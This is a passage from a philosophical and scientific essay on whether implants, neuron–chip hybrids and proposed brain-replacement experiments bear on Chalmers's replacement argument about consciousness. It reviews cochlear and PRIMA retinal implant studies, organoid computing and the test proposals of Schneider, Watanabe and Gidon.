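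People with one normal ear may also be unusual implant users. *Reduced Cochlear Implant Performance in Listeners with Single-Sided Deafness* (Jeppsen and McMurray, 2025) compared 55 of them with 55 people of similar experience who had implants in both ears. Those with one normal ear understood less speech through a single implant. They can compare the implant with a normal ear, but they may have less practice relying on it.

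### Changes with experience

Many new cochlear implant users describe voices as metallic or like a cartoon mouse, and most say that the sound improves. Dorman and colleagues describe a survey of 255 users at a German clinic. Recalling the sound years later, about 20 percent chose the word "clear" for the period soon after activation. After four to eight years of use on average, 66 percent called it clear, but only about a third did so without also choosing a word that suggested distortion.

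Direct comparisons show less improvement. Dorman, Natale and colleagues (2022), in *Upward Shifts in the Internal Representation of Frequency Can Persist*, tested five women with the shorter array an average of 8 and 35 months after activation. At the first test, four of the five needed a higher voice pitch and higher vocal-tract resonances to match the implant. At the second, all five needed a higher pitch and four needed higher resonances. One woman no longer needed a shift in resonances. Another went from no shift to one of 500 hertz, although her matches were the least close of the five.

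After 39 months, one participant called her implant's sound clear, rich and normal. Yet to match it, she raised the voice's pitch by 80 hertz, reduced its intonation to a quarter of the usual range, blurred it heavily and added a metallic quality. She rated this match 9.8. The researchers suggest that the distortions remained in her experience but became less noticeable as the sound grew familiar.

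This finding is relevant to the case against fading qualia, which assumes that rational, attentive people are roughly right about their own experience. An apparently competent adult called her hearing normal, but later judged that what she heard closely resembled badly distorted speech. However, "normal" might only have meant "what I am used to", and she recognized the distortions once she had something to compare them with. Joe, halfway along the replacement series, would keep making the same mistaken judgements in any test. Her case shows that unaided descriptions are a crude measure of experience, but it is only weak evidence that a person could be wrong in the way Joe is.

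### Pixels in place of photoreceptors

Photoreceptors are the cells at the back of the eye that respond to light. In geographic atrophy, an advanced form of age-related macular degeneration, those in the centre of the retina gradually die. People lose the detailed vision they need for reading and recognizing faces, but keep coarse vision around the edges. One patient, Sheila Irvine, told Physics World that it was "like having two black discs in my eyes".

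The PRIMA implant replaces some of the lost photoreceptors with a silicon chip 2 millimetres wide and 30 micrometres thick. Like photoreceptors, its 378 pixels turn light into an electrical signal and pass that signal to the next cells in the retina (Palanker, Le Mer and colleagues, 2022, *Simultaneous perception of prosthetic and natural vision in AMD patients*). A camera on a pair of glasses records the scene, a pocket computer processes the image, and the glasses project it onto the chip in near-infrared light. Photodiodes in each pixel convert the light into current, which stimulates the surviving bipolar cells, the neurons that normally receive signals from photoreceptors. The rest of the retina processes these signals and sends them to the brain.

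The glasses are necessary because photodiodes are much less sensitive than the cells they replace. *Decoding network-mediated retinal response to electrical stimulation* explains that photoreceptors amplify their signals enormously and work over about ten orders of magnitude of brightness, whereas photodiodes need very intense light to stimulate the retina. Infrared light does not dazzle the patient because the remaining photoreceptors do not respond to it. The projector flashes 30 times a second, fast enough for the flashes to merge, and brightens parts of the image by lengthening their flashes.

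The size of the pixels limits how much detail the patient can see. The chip covers about 7 degrees of the visual field, so each pixel, a twentieth of its width, covers

7° ÷ 20 = 0.35° = 21 arcminutes.

A person with 20/20 vision can make out details of 1 arcminute. Details of 21 arcminutes correspond to 20/420 vision, which means a person must stand 20 feet from something that a normally sighted person could make out from 420 feet. The chip has only about as many pixels as a 19-by-19 image.

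### The PRIMA trial

*Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD* (Holz, Le Mer and colleagues, 2025) reports the main clinical trial. Surgeons at 17 hospitals in five European countries implanted the chip in 38 people, whose average age was 79. After a year the researchers tested 32 of them. Of the other six, three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable.

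Of those 32 people, 26 could read at least ten more letters on an eye chart than before surgery. The average gain was about 25 letters and the largest was 59. At home, 27 people used the device to read letters, numbers or words. In *Can Retinal Implants Restore Vision?*, a clinician from the trial told the BrightFocus Foundation that patients could read again, "but not fast".

Most of the gain depended on the camera and computer. Participants could adjust the brightness and magnify the image up to twelve times. When the researchers projected test symbols directly onto the chip without magnification, average acuity was 20/417, almost exactly the limit set by the pixels. That is no better than the vision many participants still had at the edge of the damaged area. The trial had no control group, and a questionnaire about daily life showed no clear benefit. Holz and colleagues think the questionnaire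 may not have been sensitive enough for people with such poor sight.

The operation often caused complications. Nineteen participants had a total of 26 serious adverse events. The most common was raised pressure in the eye, which affected six people. Five had tears at the edge of the retina, and three had a hole in its centre. Twenty-one events occurred within two months of surgery, and 20 of these resolved within two more months. The researchers classed four events as severe and none as life-threatening. The damaged area of the retina also grew by 8.5 square millimetres in the treated eyes and by 2.5 in the other eyes, and the researchers attribute this difference to surgery. Natural vision in the treated eyes was no worse on average.

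*The EU Just Approved This First-Of-Its-Kind Ocular Implant* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the implant received European approval in July 2026. That October, its manufacturer, Science Corp. (2026), announced an average gain of 29 letters after three years. Only 18 of the original 38 participants provided vision data at three years, so those who did well may be overrepresented.

### Artificial and natural senses together

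PRIMA's glasses are transparent, so patients can see the projected image in the centre of their vision and the real scene around it. Palanker and colleagues tested whether patients could use both at once. Their earlier, smaller trial had five patients, but one had died and another could not see shapes because the chip was in the wrong layer of the eye. The remaining three looked at a screen that showed a green bar at one of four angles, while the glasses projected onto the chip a second bar that appeared white. The patients had to report the angle of each bar.

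Two patients got every answer right. The third was correct 96 percent of the time with the other eye closed and 92 percent with it open. Guessing would give the right angle for any one bar a quarter of the time. Signals from silicon and from living photoreceptors can therefore contribute to a single visual scene, and a person can attend to both.

Prosthetic vision still looks different from natural sight. It has no colour except a yellowish white, and patients say they can see large facial features, such as a hairline, but cannot identify faces. They also see smooth, continuous lines, although the chip produces a pattern of separate points. *Simulation of prosthetic vision with PRIMA system and enhancement of face representation* (2025) reports that nobody yet knows which part of the visual system smooths the points into lines.

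Some people with cochlear implants similarly combine natural and artificial hearing within one ear. Dorman and colleagues tested seven people who were deaf to high frequencies in the implanted ear but could still hear low ones. They matched speech to what each person heard through the implant alone, through the remaining natural hearing alone, and through both together. The speech that matched both together was generally less distorted than the speech that matched the implant alone, with a lower voice pitch or livelier intonation, for example. The natural and artificial inputs evidently combined into one sound.

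These comparisons are slightly indirect because the cells an implant replaces have already died, so patients can't compare the implant with those cells while they are alive. PRIMA patients compare artificial vision in the centre with natural vision at the edges, which was never as sharp. Patients with one normal ear compare the implant with the opposite cochlea, and those with some remaining hearing compare the implant in one range of pitch with natural hearing in another.

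### Why a noticeable difference proves little

For *What do blind people "see" with retinal prostheses?*, Erickson-Davis and Korzybska (2021) interviewed and observed 16 people with older retinal implants. The participants described artificial vision as fundamentally different from natural sight and compared it to electrical phenomena. They had to learn to interpret the flashes. An opponent of organizational invariance might see these reports as evidence that silicon cannot produce the same experience as living cells.

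But both sides would expect crude devices to produce abnormal experiences. In terms of probability,

new odds = old odds × P(difference | material matters) / P(difference | only organization matters).

When 22 electrodes replace thousands of hair cells, or 378 pixels replace a patch of photoreceptors, the nerve receives very different signals. The reports therefore have a probability close to 1 whether the material matters or only organization does, so they hardly change the odds between these two views.

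The studies link several differences to specific faults. When Dorman and colleagues switched off the deepest electrodes in five users, the matches shifted to higher resonances or a higher voice pitch. Strengthening the middle frequencies in another group reduced the average rating for muffled sound from 5.9 to 2.1 out of 10. In *Matching the pitch perception of the cochlear implanted ear*, Tóth, Németh and colleagues (2023) used comparisons with the normal ear to retune the implants of 12 people. Dennison and colleagues report that this improved the quality of their hearing.

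A defender of organizational invariance would expect these differences to shrink as the device's function improves. Many opponents would expect the same, because a device that works better sends better signals to the living brain, whatever the device is made of. Even a perfect match would not settle the matter, because an implant that gave every ganglion cell its normal signals would also leave the user's reports unchanged.

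Of the six conditions for a real case, these implants best meet the report condition, because users describe their experience in detail and others can listen to some of the results. They largely meet the removal condition where disease has destroyed the original cells. Match is poor, and coupling runs mostly one way, since the devices stimulate nerve cells but do not adjust to their activity. There is no repetition, because the replacements stop at the first stage of sensation. Reversal in Chalmers's sense is impossible, because users can switch the devices off but the lost cells cannot take over again.

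### Whether the sense organs matter to consciousness

A more basic objection to using these implants as evidence is that sense organs may supply consciousness with information without being part of what makes a person conscious. Tinted glasses change how the world looks, but nobody thinks they are part of the wearer's mind. A philosopher who believes that consciousness requires living tissue could say the same of hair cells and photoreceptors, and so could accept even a perfect silicon ear or eye without giving up that belief.

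Everyday experience supports this objection, since people see things in dreams with their eyes closed. Implants in the visual cortex, which bypass the eye and optic nerve, also support it. He and colleagues describe blind people who saw points of light when a device stimulated their cortex, and who could recognize shapes such as a Z or a W when the device activated electrodes in quick succession. At least some visual experience therefore does not require a working eye.

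Some of the cochlear results also suggest that later stages of the auditory system largely determine what a sound is like. One man's deepest working electrode lay where the natural frequency is 957 hertz, but he heard its stimulation as a tone of 109 hertz. He said that voices had not sounded too high even when the implant was first switched on. Another patient's implant delivered a band centred on 291 hertz to a place with a natural frequency of 1,357 hertz, more than two octaves higher. The patient matched the implant's sound to a voice only 15 hertz above the original, with some blurring and the high frequencies removed.

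The five women's persistently raised pitch shows that the brain does not always compensate. But this does not answer the objection that sense organs only *cause* changes in experience and are not part of its basis. To separate the two possibilities, an experimenter would have to replace the sense organ while keeping all later activity the same. The person would then give the same reports whether or not the organ was part of the basis of experience.

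A defender of the replacement argument can reply that a sensory implant is only the first in a series of replacements. The retina is a layered network of neurons that develops from the same tissue as the brain, so it is hard to say where supplying information ends and consciousness begins. An opponent who draws the line at the optic nerve needs a reason not to draw it further in, for example at the first visual area of the cortex. This weakens the opponent's position somewhat, but a boundary can exist without being sharp.

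Engineers have already placed devices at several points along the visual pathway. PRIMA stimulates bipolar cells, the older Argus II stimulates ganglion cells, which are the next main stage, and cortical implants act further along. A device that bypasses more of the pathway must do more of the processing itself. The best acuity with Argus II was 20/1262, although it was measured with a different test from PRIMA's. Cortical implants mostly produce points of light and simple shapes. They also send signals to living cortex rather than performing its functions, so someone who raises the objection can treat them as sense organs placed deeper in the head.

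## Cultured neurons joined to chips

Cochlear and retinal implants add electronics to a person's nervous system. Researchers also connect chips to neurons grown in a dish, either to repair a damaged culture or to use the cells as part of a computer. The neurons usually grow on a multielectrode array, a plate of tiny metal contacts that record spikes and stimulate the cells with current. A culture cannot report experience, but experimenters can cut it, reconnect it and add artificial parts in ways that surgeons would not try on a patient.

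### Repairing a culture cut in two

BrainBow, a European project that ran from 2012 to 2015, used a chip to repair a culture that the researchers had cut in two. Buccelli and colleagues published the results in 2019, and *Neuromorphic-Based Neuroprostheses for Brain Rewiring* (Chiappalone, Cota and colleagues, 2022) reviewed them.

The team grew neurons from the cortex of rat embryos in two groups. A mask kept the groups' cell bodies apart, but fibres grew through its narrow channels and connected the groups. The culture produced network bursts, brief episodes in which neurons in both groups fired together. After the team cut the fibres with a laser, both groups stayed active, but their bursts no longer coincided.

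One repair, called bidirectional bridging, replaced the missing fibres with electronics that stimulated each group whenever the other produced a burst. In separate experiments, a chip running a network of artificial spiking neurons replaced an entire group. A burst in the living culture made the device stimulate ten of the chip's excitatory neurons. If this set off a burst in the artificial network, the device sent a pulse back to the culture. The artificial network also produced bursts of its own, which stimulated the living cells.

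Unlike a bridge, which relays signals between two surviving parts, a replacement has its own state, so its response depends on its recent activity. In one example, the living culture responded to a burst from the artificial network. A simple relay would have passed the returning signal on, but the signal had little effect because the artificial network had only just fired.

The team measured recovery by the cross-correlation between the groups, which reflects how often they fire together. In a simple version,

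C = N_AB / √(N_A × N_B)

where N_A and N_B are the numbers of short time intervals in which each group fires, and N_AB is the number in which both do. If each group fires in 100 intervals and 40 of these coincide, C is 0.4. The correlation was high before the cut and zero after it. Bridging partly restored it, and it returned to zero when bridging stopped. The artificial network also restored it partly. Chiappalone and colleagues describe both recoveries only as partial.

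This measure may overstate the repair, because any device that reliably made one group fire just after the other would raise the correlation, whatever information the original fibres had carried. The laser cut the fibres, but the team didn't remove either living group, and both took part in the experiment with the artificial network.

The artificial network was not a functional isomorph of a group of living neurons either. It used simplified neurons, and an early description of the project, *In vitro large-scale experimental and theoretical studies*, describes the goal as reproducing a circuit's function "without replicating its specific architecture". The experiment does satisfy two-way coupling, since signals passed in both directions and the device responded in less than a millisecond.

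Other groups have used both approaches on slices of nervous tissue. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, describes electronic bridges intended to reconnect the hippocampus with neighbouring cortex, within one slice or between two. An experiment by George and colleagues is more like the lobster replacement. *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2025) reports that George's team connected a slice of spinal cord from a newborn rat to an artificial spiking network, which restored rhythmic bursts that the slice had lost in isolation.

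### Larger real-time hybrids

The artificial part of a hybrid circuit can now contain thousands of neurons. *Closed-loop control of a modular neuromorphic biohybrid* (2018) describes nine neuromorphic chips that emulate 2,880 neurons and 12.7 million synapses, a network similar in size to the recorded region of the culture it was coupled to. In *Toward neuroprosthetic real-time communication from in silico to biological neuronal network*, an artificial network stimulates a living culture with patterns of light but receives no signals from it.

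Size and speed are not enough to make the two parts work as one network. *A UDP Packet Format Establishing Adress Event Representation Communication* (2025) calls a hybrid "seamless" if the hardware operates in the same dynamical regime as the living network, for instance by producing similar kinds of bursts, and if close coupling produces meaningful joint activity. These requirements are weaker than functional isomorphism, since two networks can be in the same regime and respond differently to a particular input.

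Beaubois, Cheslet and colleagues (2024), in *BiœmuS*, built a system that models living cells in more detail. It simulates up to 1,024 neurons, each with six ion currents, and about a million synapses on an inexpensive circuit board. The board updates each neuron every 31 microseconds, fast enough to keep up with living tissue.

The team connected the board to organoids, lab-grown clusters of human neural tissue. Two living organoids, joined by nerve fibres, sat on a dense electrode array, while the board emulated a third. A burst in the left organoid triggered stimulation of the emulated one, and a burst in the emulated one triggered stimulation of the right organoid. The loop ran for 180 seconds, and the team repeated the experiment three times. The emulated organoid was added to the living pair, which remained intact.

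The experiment showed that the loop could run, but showed little about how well the parts worked together. The recording software counted electrical traces of the stimulation as spikes, so one pulse could trigger another without any cell firing. The team also aligned the living and artificial recordings only to within 100 milliseconds, about a hundred times the length of a spike.

Beaubois and colleagues separately tested how well an artificial network could match living cortex. They tried 80 settings, compared the results with recordings from six rats and kept the six settings that fitted best. These did not differ significantly from the rats in average firing rate, burst rate or burst length. But the team had selected them for this similarity, and a comparison with only six animals could easily miss a real difference. The match also covers only these three averages, not responses to particular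 inputs.

### Living cells as computer components

For more than twenty years, engineers have used cultured neurons to control machines. MIT Technology Review's *Rat-Brained Robot* (2002) reports the first case, a robot the size of a coffee mug controlled by neurons from rat embryos. The neurons were on a silicon chip a few feet away. *Black boxes revised* criticizes later researchers for calling similar cultures the "brain" of a robot, and questions whether the cells "control" it.

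To judge such claims, one has to know which part of the system does what. Most of these systems work as follows:

1. Software converts an image, a touch or a position in a game into electrical pulses.
2. The pulses make the neurons fire.
3. Software counts the spikes and converts them into an answer or a movement.
4. In a closed-loop system, the result affects the next set of pulses. In an open-loop system, it does not.

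The cells perform only the second step. The software around them may do most of the useful computation, and if it learns, it can improve while the cells stay the same.

Researchers at Princeton University built a device in which neurons grow around the electronics. It holds about 70,000 neurons on a three-dimensional mesh of fine wires and dozens of electrodes, according to Princeton Engineering's *New 3D device harnesses living brain cells for computing*. A thin epoxy coating makes the mesh flexible enough for soft tissue. The team followed the network for more than six months and tried ways to strengthen and weaken connections between neurons. The team's paper appeared in *Nature Electronics* in April 2026.

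The Princeton system distinguished pairs of pulse patterns that differed in location, and others that differed in timing. The cells turned each pattern into spikes, but an algorithm trained on their activity identified the pattern, according to Neuroscience News' *3D Bio-Hybrid Device Merges Neurons and Computing*. Pulses at different electrodes activate different cells, so telling locations apart requires little of the tissue. Timing is a harder test because the cells' response must depend on when the pulses arrive.

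### Organoids and Braille

In the University of Bristol study by Liu and colleagues, a robotic arm slid a touch sensor across all 26 Braille letters, ten times at each of five depths, producing 1,300 recordings. Software divided each recording into eight regions, one for each electrode in an organoid. It then used four features of the touch in each region to set the number, strength, length and delay of that electrode's pulses. The organoids were half a millimetre wide, and the team worked with them over the internet through a service run by the company FinalSpark.

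After each set of pulses, software counted the spikes at each of the eight electrodes for half a second. It passed the counts to a support vector machine, a standard program that learns to sort examples into categories. The program identified 61 percent of letters from one organoid's spikes, compared with 3.85 percent for guessing. In another run, it identified 59, 62 and 67 percent from three organoids tested separately, and 83 percent when it received the counts from all three together.

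The three organoids did not exchange signals. Software combined their spike counts, giving the program 24 numbers for each letter instead of eight. *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026) describes the organoids as "working together" and reports that scientists are unsure why three did better than one. Liu and colleagues note that extra numbers generally make categories easier to separate, and that one organoid's response can make up for a poor response from another.

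The study has no comparison without organoids, which makes the cells' contribution hard to judge. The pulses already carried information about the letter, and the cells could not add to it. In the notation of information theory,

I(letter; spikes) ≤ I(letter; pulses)

where I is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. The organoids could still have helped by converting the information into a form that a simple program could use more easily. To find out, the researchers would have to train the same program directly on the 32 pulse settings, four for each of the eight electrodes. If it scored above 83 percent, the organoids would have made the task harder.

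The set-up was also open-loop, meaning the program's output had no effect on the organoids. The experiment therefore trained only the software to recognize Braille.

### Doom and the robot dog

The Australian company Cortical Labs sells the CL1, a self-contained unit that keeps neurons alive and exchanges signals with them. In early 2026 the company posted a video of 200,000 human neurons on a chip playing *Doom*, a 1993 shooting game. The character moved and fired clumsily and often died, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*.

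Sean Cole, an independent researcher who wrote software for the demonstration, warned that the cells might not be responsible for all of the play. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, quotes him saying that the decoder, the software that turns spikes into moves, "tends to start becoming a policy head". That is, it may learn to choose good moves itself, whatever the neurons do. Cole included settings that disable the cells' contribution so that others could check, a comparison missing from the Braille study.

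In October 2026 Cortical Labs demonstrated a four-legged robot that neurons steered towards a target on a simple map. Software translated the cells' activity into movement and gave the cells feedback (Nield, 2026, *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*). Nield doesn't say what controlled the legs. Brett Kagan, the company's chief executive, said that robots already walk and run well but have trouble deciding where and when to act. His comment suggests that the neurons chose the robot's direction rather than coordinating its steps.

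Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe have studied a similar task in simulation. Neurons directed a virtual agent around a grid in search of a reward, and the researchers tried almost 1,300 combinations of signals over more than 4,000 hours. If no combination had any real effect, about 65 would still pass a test at the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. The researchers would have to retest the best combinations, preferably in fresh cultures, to know whether the neurons had learned anything.

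### An implant that carries its own neurons

Science Corporation, the maker of the PRIMA retinal chip, is developing an implant that uses living neurons to connect electronics to the brain. Conventional electrodes damage tissue as they enter it. The company says in *Biohybrid neural interfaces* that destroying 10,000 cells to record from 1,000 might be acceptable after a serious injury, but the damage becomes a problem as the number of electrodes grows.

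Science Corporation's design starts with neurons grown from stem cells. Their cell bodies stay in the device, and only their axons and dendrites grow into the brain, where they form synapses with the patient's own neurons. The company's *Biohybrid* describes how signals would pass in each direction. To send a signal to the brain, the device uses a microscopic light to activate one of the device's neurons, which engineers have genetically modified to respond to light. The neuron then signals to the brain through its synapses. In the other direction, an electrode detects when activity in the brain makes a neuron in the device fire.

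The neurons would therefore do the job of Chalmers's transducers, and they would release real neurotransmitters. The company suggests using different types of neuron to deliver different transmitters, such as dopamine and glutamate.

The idea has a human precedent from 1996, when a patient received an electrode inside a small glass cone, with chemicals that encouraged the patient's own neurons to grow into it. The company's microscope images of its own design show that fibres from implanted neurons have spread in brain tissue. This is evidence that the neurons grow into the brain, but not that they carry useful signals or can take over a lost function. The clinical results the company announced in autumn 2026 came from PRIMA, not from this implant.

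### Starting from silicon

A replacement series can run in either direction. A circuit with *n* parts, each either living or artificial, has 2ⁿ possible combinations. The lobster's pyloric circuit has fourteen neurons, so it has 16,384 possible combinations. Replacing its living neurons with artificial ones one at a time produces a series of fifteen systems, including the all-living and all-artificial circuits. Replacing the artificial neurons with living ones in the reverse order passes through the same fifteen systems.

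Chalmers's argument also works in reverse. If a silicon isomorph of a person had no experience, experience would have to appear, suddenly or gradually, as living neurons replaced its chips. In the gradual case, the being midway through would be like Joe, who has faint experience but insists that it is vivid. The premises are the same, so starting from silicon does not make the argument stronger.

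Adding neurons to a machine exposes the weakness of the simple induction that some critics attribute to Chalmers, in which replacing one neuron never removes consciousness. If we start with a machine we assume is unconscious, it seems just as plausible that adding one neuron never creates consciousness, which leads to the conclusion that a living brain is unconscious. The induction therefore doesn't help decide between the two views.

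Existing cell-based computers are not early steps in such a series, which would have to start with a functional isomorph of a brain and have each living cell take over the role of a particular artificial part. A computer that plays *Doom* has no such part for the neurons to replace. The emulated organoid is closer because its artificial neurons have living counterparts, but replacing them one by one with living cells would produce an organoid rather than a person.

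### When both parts matter

These systems show that living and artificial parts can both affect what a single system does. A good way to test this is to disable each part in turn, or replace its signals with random ones, and see whether the output changes. When the BrainBow bridge stopped, the groups' correlation disappeared, so the artificial part affected the output. The living part did too, because without the cells there would be no activity to correlate. For *Doom*, the answer depends on what happens with Cole's settings.

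Living cells can contribute more or less to a hybrid system than their proportion suggests. A culture of 200,000 neurons might have no effect on a game if the software doesn't use their signals, while ten neurons might have a large effect. Sometimes there is no correct way to divide the credit between the living and artificial parts. If a hybrid scores 100 points when both parts work and none when either is disabled, each part accounts for all 100 points, and the two shares add up to 200 percent. Anyone who claims that consciousness depends on how much of a system is living would have to specify whether they mean its share of the cells, the connections or the causal work.

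### Why performing a task is not evidence of experience

In 2022, Kagan and colleagues published an experiment in which cultured neurons played the video game *Pong*. The paper's title says that the cells "exhibit sentience". In a weak sense, sentience is just responding to stimuli, which the cells clearly did. But the word more often means having experiences, and improving at the game is not evidence of that.

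Ordinary software can play *Pong*, sort Braille letters and steer a robot towards a target, and few people think it feels anything. If a system can perform a task equally well with or without conscious experience, its success is not evidence either way. Learning doesn't help to settle the question, because devices much simpler than a culture, such as the artificial synapse between two rat neurons, also change with use.

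Behaviour is better evidence of experience in other people than in a culture, because other people's brains are organized like ours and they can describe what they feel. A culture has the same kind of cells but lacks that organization and cannot describe anything. Poor performance is not evidence against experience either, since people have experiences while dreaming, when they perform no task. If cultured neurons have some faint experience, a game score is unlikely to reveal it.

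## Proposed tests on a conscious subject

Neurons in a dish cannot describe what a replacement does to their experience, if they have any, so several researchers have proposed experiments on people. The philosopher Susan Schneider would replace parts of a person's brain with chips and ask whether anything seems to be missing. The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe would connect one living hemisphere to an artificial one and ask what the person sees. Gidon and colleagues would record a person's brain activity and force the same neurons to repeat it. Nobody has carried out any of these experiments, and there is reason to doubt that the subject's answers would settle the question even if the equipment worked.

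### Schneider's chip test

Schneider (2016) imagines a clinic in 2045 that upgrades ageing brains by gradually replacing their parts with microchips. She gave a fuller account of the test in a 2019 book. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. Engineers build a chip to do the work of a small brain region that contributes to some kind of experience, such as part of the visual field.
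2. With the subject awake, the team suppresses activity in that region and connects the chip in its place.
3. The subject introspects, meaning that they examine their own experience, and reports whether any of it has disappeared.
4. If some has, the team stops and tries to build a better chip. If not, it goes on to the next region.

Each replaced region must be smaller than anything a theory of consciousness treats as crucial, so that a bad chip removes only part of the subject's experience and the subject can still notice the loss. Schneider trusts a person with one small replacement, but would not trust a person with an all-silicon brain who claimed to be conscious.

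If the subject reports a loss of experience, that is weak evidence that the chip is made of the wrong material, because the fault might lie in the design or the wiring. Schneider would blame the material only after years of failed attempts. If the subject reports no loss, she concludes that the material can support experience in the right setting. She is mainly interested in artificial intelligence, so the chip must have the same material and design as the machine being assessed. Even after a good result, that machine might still lack the right organization.

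A commenter on Schneider's post pointed out another problem with a negative result. If the surgeons used a piece of a friend's brain instead of a chip, the subject might still lose part of their visual field, because any experience in the transplanted tissue might not be the subject's own. Nobody would conclude from this loss that living tissue cannot support experience, so the same loss with a chip would not show that silicon cannot support it.

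The chip test builds on existing neural prostheses. The closest precedent is a hippocampal device in rats, which substituted for a connection that a drug had suppressed. Magnetic pulses through the skull can also briefly disrupt a patch of human cortex. But no device yet performs all the functions of a cortical region.

### Watanabe's artificial hemisphere

Each hemisphere of the brain receives signals from the opposite half of the visual field. Most of the nerve fibres joining the hemispheres run through a thick bundle called the corpus callosum, which surgeons sometimes cut to treat severe epilepsy. Researchers test these "split-brain" patients by flashing pictures to one side of the point where the patient is looking. *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain* gives the duration as 100 milliseconds, which is too short for the patient to move their eyes and show the picture to the other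 hemisphere. Patients can typically name a picture on the right, which reaches the hemisphere that controls speech. They typically can't name one on the left, but they can often pick out the matching object with their left hand. Roger Sperry, who led the early experiments, concluded that each hemisphere had its own stream of consciousness.

Watanabe (2014), in *Turing Test for Machine Consciousness and the Chaotic Spatiotemporal Fluctuation Hypothesis*, proposed to use this arrangement as a test. If fibres can unite two living hemispheres in a single visual experience, they might also unite a living one with a machine. Later accounts of the project add practical details:

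1. Engineers reconstruct the wiring of a dead person's brain from electron microscope images of thin slices. They build a simulated network of spiking neurons with the same connections and train it on a lifetime's worth of video (Research Features' *Rethinking our consciousness* describes this stage).
2. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum and two smaller bundles, the anterior and posterior commissures. They insert a flat, double-sided array of electrodes, with a coating of living tissue that encourages the cut fibres to attach, according to the University of Tokyo.
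3. The array connects one of the subject's hemispheres to the artificial hemisphere, which takes over the other half of the visual field.
4. The subject reports whether the two halves appear as a unified whole.

If the subject sees the side of the visual field that the artificial hemisphere processes, Watanabe concludes that this hemisphere is conscious and that its experience has joined the subject's. If the subject sees nothing on that side, the machine may not be conscious, or the link may be too poor to unite two separate streams of consciousness. Split-brain patients illustrate the second possibility, since the speaking hemisphere cannot report what the other one sees.

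The positive result depends on each hemisphere producing its own share of visual experience, which OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), the announcement of a talk by Watanabe, calls a "master-master" system. If the living hemisphere instead builds a picture of the whole scene from the signals it receives, the artificial hemisphere could supply half the scene without being conscious, much as an eye does. Split-brain patients are only indirect evidence on this point because they show what a hemisphere can do alone, which may differ from what it does when connected to the other.

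Researchers have already connected living networks to simulated ones in real time, but on a far smaller scale than the proposed tests would need. The corpus callosum has roughly 200 million fibres, and the largest recording array that Gidon and colleagues could find in 2022 had 65,536 channels, about one for every 3,000 fibres. Cut fibres in the adult brain also regrow poorly. Watanabe told Research Features in 2022 that the hardware might be ready in a decade or so, and that making the network behave like a mammal's brain would be harder. That work has so far reached models of part of a fruit fly's visual system, which his group presented in 2025, according to publications listed by the University of Tokyo.

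The artificial hemisphere would also not be a copy of the one it replaces, which matters for testing a replacement series. It would start from another person's wiring and acquire its own settings in training. Still, according to a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, the method is more plausible than replacing neurons one by one, which the post calls a remote prospect.

Watanabe has also proposed a simpler experiment, in which an artificial link would connect an animal's two living hemispheres. He suggests that average neural activity carries the content of experience, while chaotic fluctuations around the average are consciousness itself. The link could filter out the fluctuations. If an animal could compare objects on its left and right through the full link but not through the filtered one, Watanabe would count this as strong support for his hypothesis. The support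 would be weaker than that, because the filter might also remove ordinary information the animal needs for the comparison. The experiment includes no artificial brain tissue, so it would not test whether silicon can support experience.

### Replaying a recorded brain

The replay experiment of Gidon and colleagues, in which recorded spikes make a participant press a button to report a green light a second time, has three steps:

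1. An amplifier holds the voltage of each cell body at its recorded values. This overrides all other inputs, so each neuron fires on schedule whatever its neighbours do.
2. The team blocks every synapse by shining light on receptors that it has genetically modified to close when illuminated. The replay goes on, and the neurons fire exactly as before.
3. Surgeons cut out the visual cortex and keep it alive while the replay continues in both pieces. They could keep dividing the brain until its neurons were scattered.

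Voltage clamp forces a cell's voltage to follow a command, whereas dynamic clamp lets it vary. When researchers used voltage clamp to replay a recorded spike at a large synapse in the squid, the receiving cell responded almost exactly as it had to the original. Optogenetics, which controls cells with light, is also common in animal research. Brain tissue that surgeons remove from epilepsy patients can survive for a couple of days. The main obstacle is again scale, since a human brain has more than a million neurons for each channel of the 65,536-channel array.

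Gidon and colleagues ask at which step the participant would stop experiencing green. Each answer has a cost.

| Where experience ends | What this would imply | Who might accept it |
|---|---|---|
| At the replay | The same spikes can occur with or without experience, so the causal relations between neurons matter | Defenders of integrated information theory |
| When the synapses close | Something at the synapse matters besides its effect on firing | Those who think synaptic chemistry matters |
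| When surgeons remove the visual cortex | The brain's physical layout matters | Those who identify consciousness with the brain's electromagnetic field |
| Never | Scattered neurons can share an experience | Those who think that the right neurons need only fire in the right pattern |

Several prominent theories have no clear way to avoid the last answer. Recurrent processing theory, for example, links consciousness to feedback between cortical areas. If feedback matters only because it makes certain neurons fire, a replay can make them fire without feedback. Gidon and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a theory two of them helped develop, which links consciousness to how certain cortical neurons combine inputs from different dendrites. The electrode at the cell body bypasses the dendrites.

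Organizational invariance could hold whether or not the participant is conscious. The principle covers only systems that share a brain's organization, and the replayed brain does not. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a version of functionalism that requires a system not only to match the actual sequence of states but also to respond correctly to interventions. Someone who holds this view can deny that the replayed brain is conscious. If it is conscious, then a different organization can also support experience, which the principle allows.

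Gidon and colleagues call the experiment a "decisive strategy" for finding out whether neural activity or cause and effect is the basis of consciousness. It could be decisive only if someone could tell whether the participant was conscious, but the participant presses the button in every case because the amplifiers drive the neurons that control the hand. Their suggestion that a replay might let scientists study pain in animals without causing suffering has the same problem, since an animal would show the same signs of agony whether or not it suffered.

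Asking the participant afterwards would probably not show whether they experienced green during the replay. In the first step the synapses still work and the neurons fire in the original order, so the brain might store much the same memory as it did after the real light. The participant could then sincerely remember seeing green without having experienced it.

A partial replay would leave the subject free to speak. Gidon and colleagues point out that if causal relations between neurons are essential, engineers trying to improve a blind patient's visual experience by stimulating more of the visual cortex might reduce it instead. However, the patient will report normal sight if the stimulated area sends the rest of the brain the signals that normal sight would produce, and if it sends the wrong signals, any complaint could be due to those signals rather than to a loss of experience in the stimulated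 area.

### Why doubters should also doubt the reports

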